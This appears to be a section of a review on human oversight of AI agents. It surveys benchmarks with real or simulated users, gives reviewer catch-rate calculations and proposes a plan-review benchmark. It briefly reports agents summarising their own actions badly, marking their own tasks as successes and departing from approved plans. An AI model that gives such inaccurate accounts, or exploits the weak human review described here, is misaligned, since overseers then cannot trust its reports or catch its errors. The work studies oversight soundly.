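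On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it had left none for the person to answer. People were therefore mostly reviewing the AI's answers in smaller portions. This would explain why their mistakes came to resemble Gemini's, and it leaves open whether they would do better if they had to judge each piece themselves. Like Mitchell and colleagues, Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement first. They also suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict.

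People and AI models make different mistakes, so combining their answers could help a great deal. Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, answered 65.3% of the questions correctly by itself. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and the unaided people's would have raised that to 78.0%. But none of the rules that Shi and colleagues tried came close to this consistently. Across 260 combinations of questions, models and measures of confidence, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the more accurate of the two sources.

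Xu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. They see the main bottleneck as routing, or deciding which questions to send to a person, and designing assistance that helps people catch the AI's errors. On their deception questions, the model's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. Routing by confidence can also miss problems that arise only from a combination of steps in a plan. An agent could be rightly confident that step 3 stores the backup and that step 8 saves the key, and so have no reason to show a person the two together.

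## Benchmarks that put a person in the loop

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the results. Most benchmarks run the agent alone and, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out, don't measure how well a system supports human oversight. Some include a person who can answer the agent's questions, correct it or take over. The person may be real or a simulated user, meaning a language model playing the part. These benchmarks usually measure how often the task succeeds, and some also count how often the person stepped in.

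### Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) uses three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. The person and the agent share a workspace, and either can act or send a message at any time.

In the simulated condition, GPT-4o plays the user and has information that the agent lacks, such as the budget for the trip. In the real condition, 99 people completed 150 sessions with an agent that also ran on GPT-4o. They then compared the result with what an agent had produced alone from the initial request.

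| Task | Preferred the joint result (95% interval) | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | 86% (76–96%) | 3.8 |
| Data analysis | 74% (62–86%) | 4.1 |
| Related work | 66% (53–79%) | 3.1 |

These large gains don't show that people caught errors, because participants could tell the agent what they wanted during the session, while the agent working alone had only the first request. The participants were also judging work they had helped to make.

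The simulated condition gave a more mixed result. Among finished trips, the better of two collaborative GPT-4o agents scored 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o alone. But it finished only 74% of trips within the 30-step limit, while GPT-4o alone finished 87%. If an unfinished trip counts as zero, the averages are 0.49 with a user and 0.52 without. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with a user (0.64) than without (0.57). Both models are now about two years old.

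Shao and colleagues also read the 150 real sessions and found communication failures by the agent in 65% of them, such as not saying what it was doing or summarising its actions badly. The figure for simulated sessions was 80%. These figures don't measure how many errors people overlooked, but someone who relies on a wrong summary has little chance of finding the error behind it.

To test whether the simulated user was realistic, the researchers showed people pairs of sessions. Those who thought they could tell which session had a simulated user were right 57% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. But a language model can write like a person and still catch errors that a person would miss.

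### Magentic-UI with a simulated user

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, coding and file reading. The agent ran on GPT-4o. A simulated user commented on its plan, helped when asked, and gave the final answer if the agent had none.

| | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | |
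| With a user on a stronger model (o4-mini) | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user on the same model, but with notes | 51.9% | 10% |

The notes included a human-written solution to each question, which often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user to guide the agent without revealing the answer. It still revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks in which the agent gave the final answer.

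The user with notes raised the number of correct answers by about 35, but also supplied the final answer in about 29 tasks (18%). If most of those answers were right, they could account for much of the gain, and the agent's own work may have improved much less than the total did.

Mozannar and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. That would be true of a real user who was as knowledgeable and attentive as the simulated user, but few people have a written solution beside them. The test is also weak evidence about long plans, since the median plan had two steps.

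### Counting how often people step in

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension that shows the agent's next action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can also pause the agent, do a few steps by hand and let it continue. The test had 27 web tasks.

| | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task | Interventions per task |
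|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 | |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 | |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 | |

When people worked with GPT-4o, they took only 15% of the steps, and the success rate was nearly double that of the agent alone. The pair's lead over a person working alone is less certain, because it amounts to one or two tasks out of 27. People working with the much weaker Llama model did slightly worse than people working alone.

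The people in the loop were three of the researchers. They knew the tool and its weaknesses and were presumably watching closely. They mostly stepped in when the agent was stuck or did something plainly wrong, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order. Actions go ahead after five seconds unless the user intervenes, so a distracted user would let them all through. The agent also marks its own task as a success or failure, and the person can overrule it. If the success rates are based on these marks, an error that neither the agent nor the person noticed counts as a success.

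### Benchmarks of questions and interruptions

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether an agent asks for help at the right time. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) takes 300 programming and database tasks and removes, obscures or contradicts three to five necessary facts in each. One task asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how short a quick stop is. The agent can question a simulated person, played by a language model that has the list of missing facts. If a question is about one of those facts, the model supplies it. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

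The benchmark scores the questions as well as the result:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that address a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its score is only 14.5%.

In April, the tested models solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 4–24% when they had to ask for them. Newer models do far better. In December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, apparently as percentages of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in April but 38 on this leaderboard, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable,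 but the newer models' gains are much larger than that difference.

In the April results, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read just the task description. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that emerge during the work, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary tasks. Still, someone who approves a plan before the agent has looked around may do so before the important questions have come up. In the database move, an agent that found a fourth program in the old machine's connection records could ask about it, so the reviewer would no longer have to remember the tax return unprompted.

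To test how agents respond when a person speaks up, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted them about 60% of the way through 165 web tasks with a scripted message that added, changed or withdrew a requirement. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, which is now about a year old, completed 91 tasks when the message added a requirement, compared with 22 when it never received the message. Even with a correct and timely interruption, it failed to complete 74 tasks, though some may have been too hard for it anyway.

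In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked how much of an agent's work people would have to review to reach a chosen level of reliability. On 750 audits of medical records, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The agents state their confidence in each answer, and reviewers waste less time when an agent reports lower confidence on the answers it gets wrong. But the method takes a model of the human reviewer as an input, so the review percentages hold only if real reviewers perform as that model assumes.

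### What a correction is worth, and whether anyone makes it

Suppose a benchmark included the database move, and the simulated user's instructions said that telephone numbers must keep their leading zeros. When the agent presents its plan, the simulated user checks step 11 against the instructions and asks for a text field, and the copy succeeds. This shows that one comment is enough to save the numbers, but not whether an administrator reading the twentieth plan of the day would think about the zeros.

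The difference can be large. Let S be the share of runs that succeed without review, c the catch rate, and f the share of catches that lead to a successful repair. Ignoring false alarms:

Success with review = S + (1 − S) × c × f

If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and 90% of repairs work, a user who catches every error raises success to 96%. Success would be 79% with the 54% catch rate from the Microsoft study of finished web tasks, and 65% with the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. A benchmark whose simulated user already has the right answer mostly measures how often repairs work (f) and provides little information about how often users catch errors (c).

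Simulated users are also easier to work with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give more information at once and pushed back less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could shift by 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

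The real customers were not always reliable judges either. Of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, they considered 70.6% successful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the automatic score misses much of what users care about, and later audits did find faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. But some customers may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong order or booking.

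### What a benchmark of plan review would need

None of these benchmarks measures how often people catch a flawed plan. One that did would need planted flaws, sound plans for comparison, and real reviewers who work long enough to get tired. A workable version might look like this:

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Plans | 40 per reviewer, each with 20 steps, written by a current agent |
| Flaws | One flawed step or omission in 4 of the 40 plans, at random positions in the session |
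| Reviewers | 80 people who do this kind of work, assigned at random to whole-plan or step-by-step review |
| Session | About four hours, or six minutes per plan |
| Scores | Catches, false alarms and time |

Four flaws in 800 steps is one in 200, the rate used earlier for a reviewer's day. Each form of review would get 160 chances to catch a flaw. That is usually enough to tell a catch rate of 30% from one of 45% if the judgements are independent. But some people are consistently better at catching flaws than others, so somewhat more reviewers would be needed. An extra group with flaws in half of its plans would show how much of the difficulty comes from flaws being rare.

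The flaws should include missing steps, side effects and harmful combinations as well as wrong steps, because step-by-step review probably makes some kinds easier to catch and others harder. Reviewers also have to be able to find the flaws. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a low-level command. Reviewers would also need a fair chance to know about the tax program, for instance from a briefing on the company a few days earlier. Agents that depart from their plans need a separate test, in which reviewers see the log.

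Experts should check the plans that are meant to be error-free, and run them on a copy of the system, before reviewers see them. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a real flaw that nobody planted would be marked as raising a false alarm. Reviewers should get credit for catching an error only if they say what is wrong.

Both groups should be able to open the whole plan, so that they differ in how they review it, not in what they can see. If people who go step by step catch more flaws but take twice as long, whole-plan reviewers might do as well given the same time. A third group with a fixed time limit could test this.

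A benchmark also has to weigh misses against false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving AI reviewers a detailed record of the work reduced misses from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of sound and flawed items, the record is worth having only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold rises as flaws become rarer, and would be 135 times if one plan in ten were flawed.

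AI reviewers could check the same plans for comparison. *ReplayRCA* (2026) already scores AI supervisors by how much damage they prevent in 87 agent runs, 25 of which would have succeeded without intervention. One supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, intervened in 8 of those 25. Interrupting these runs did little harm in that environment, but if a reviewer kept sending back a person's sound plans, that person would soon have reason to ignore it.
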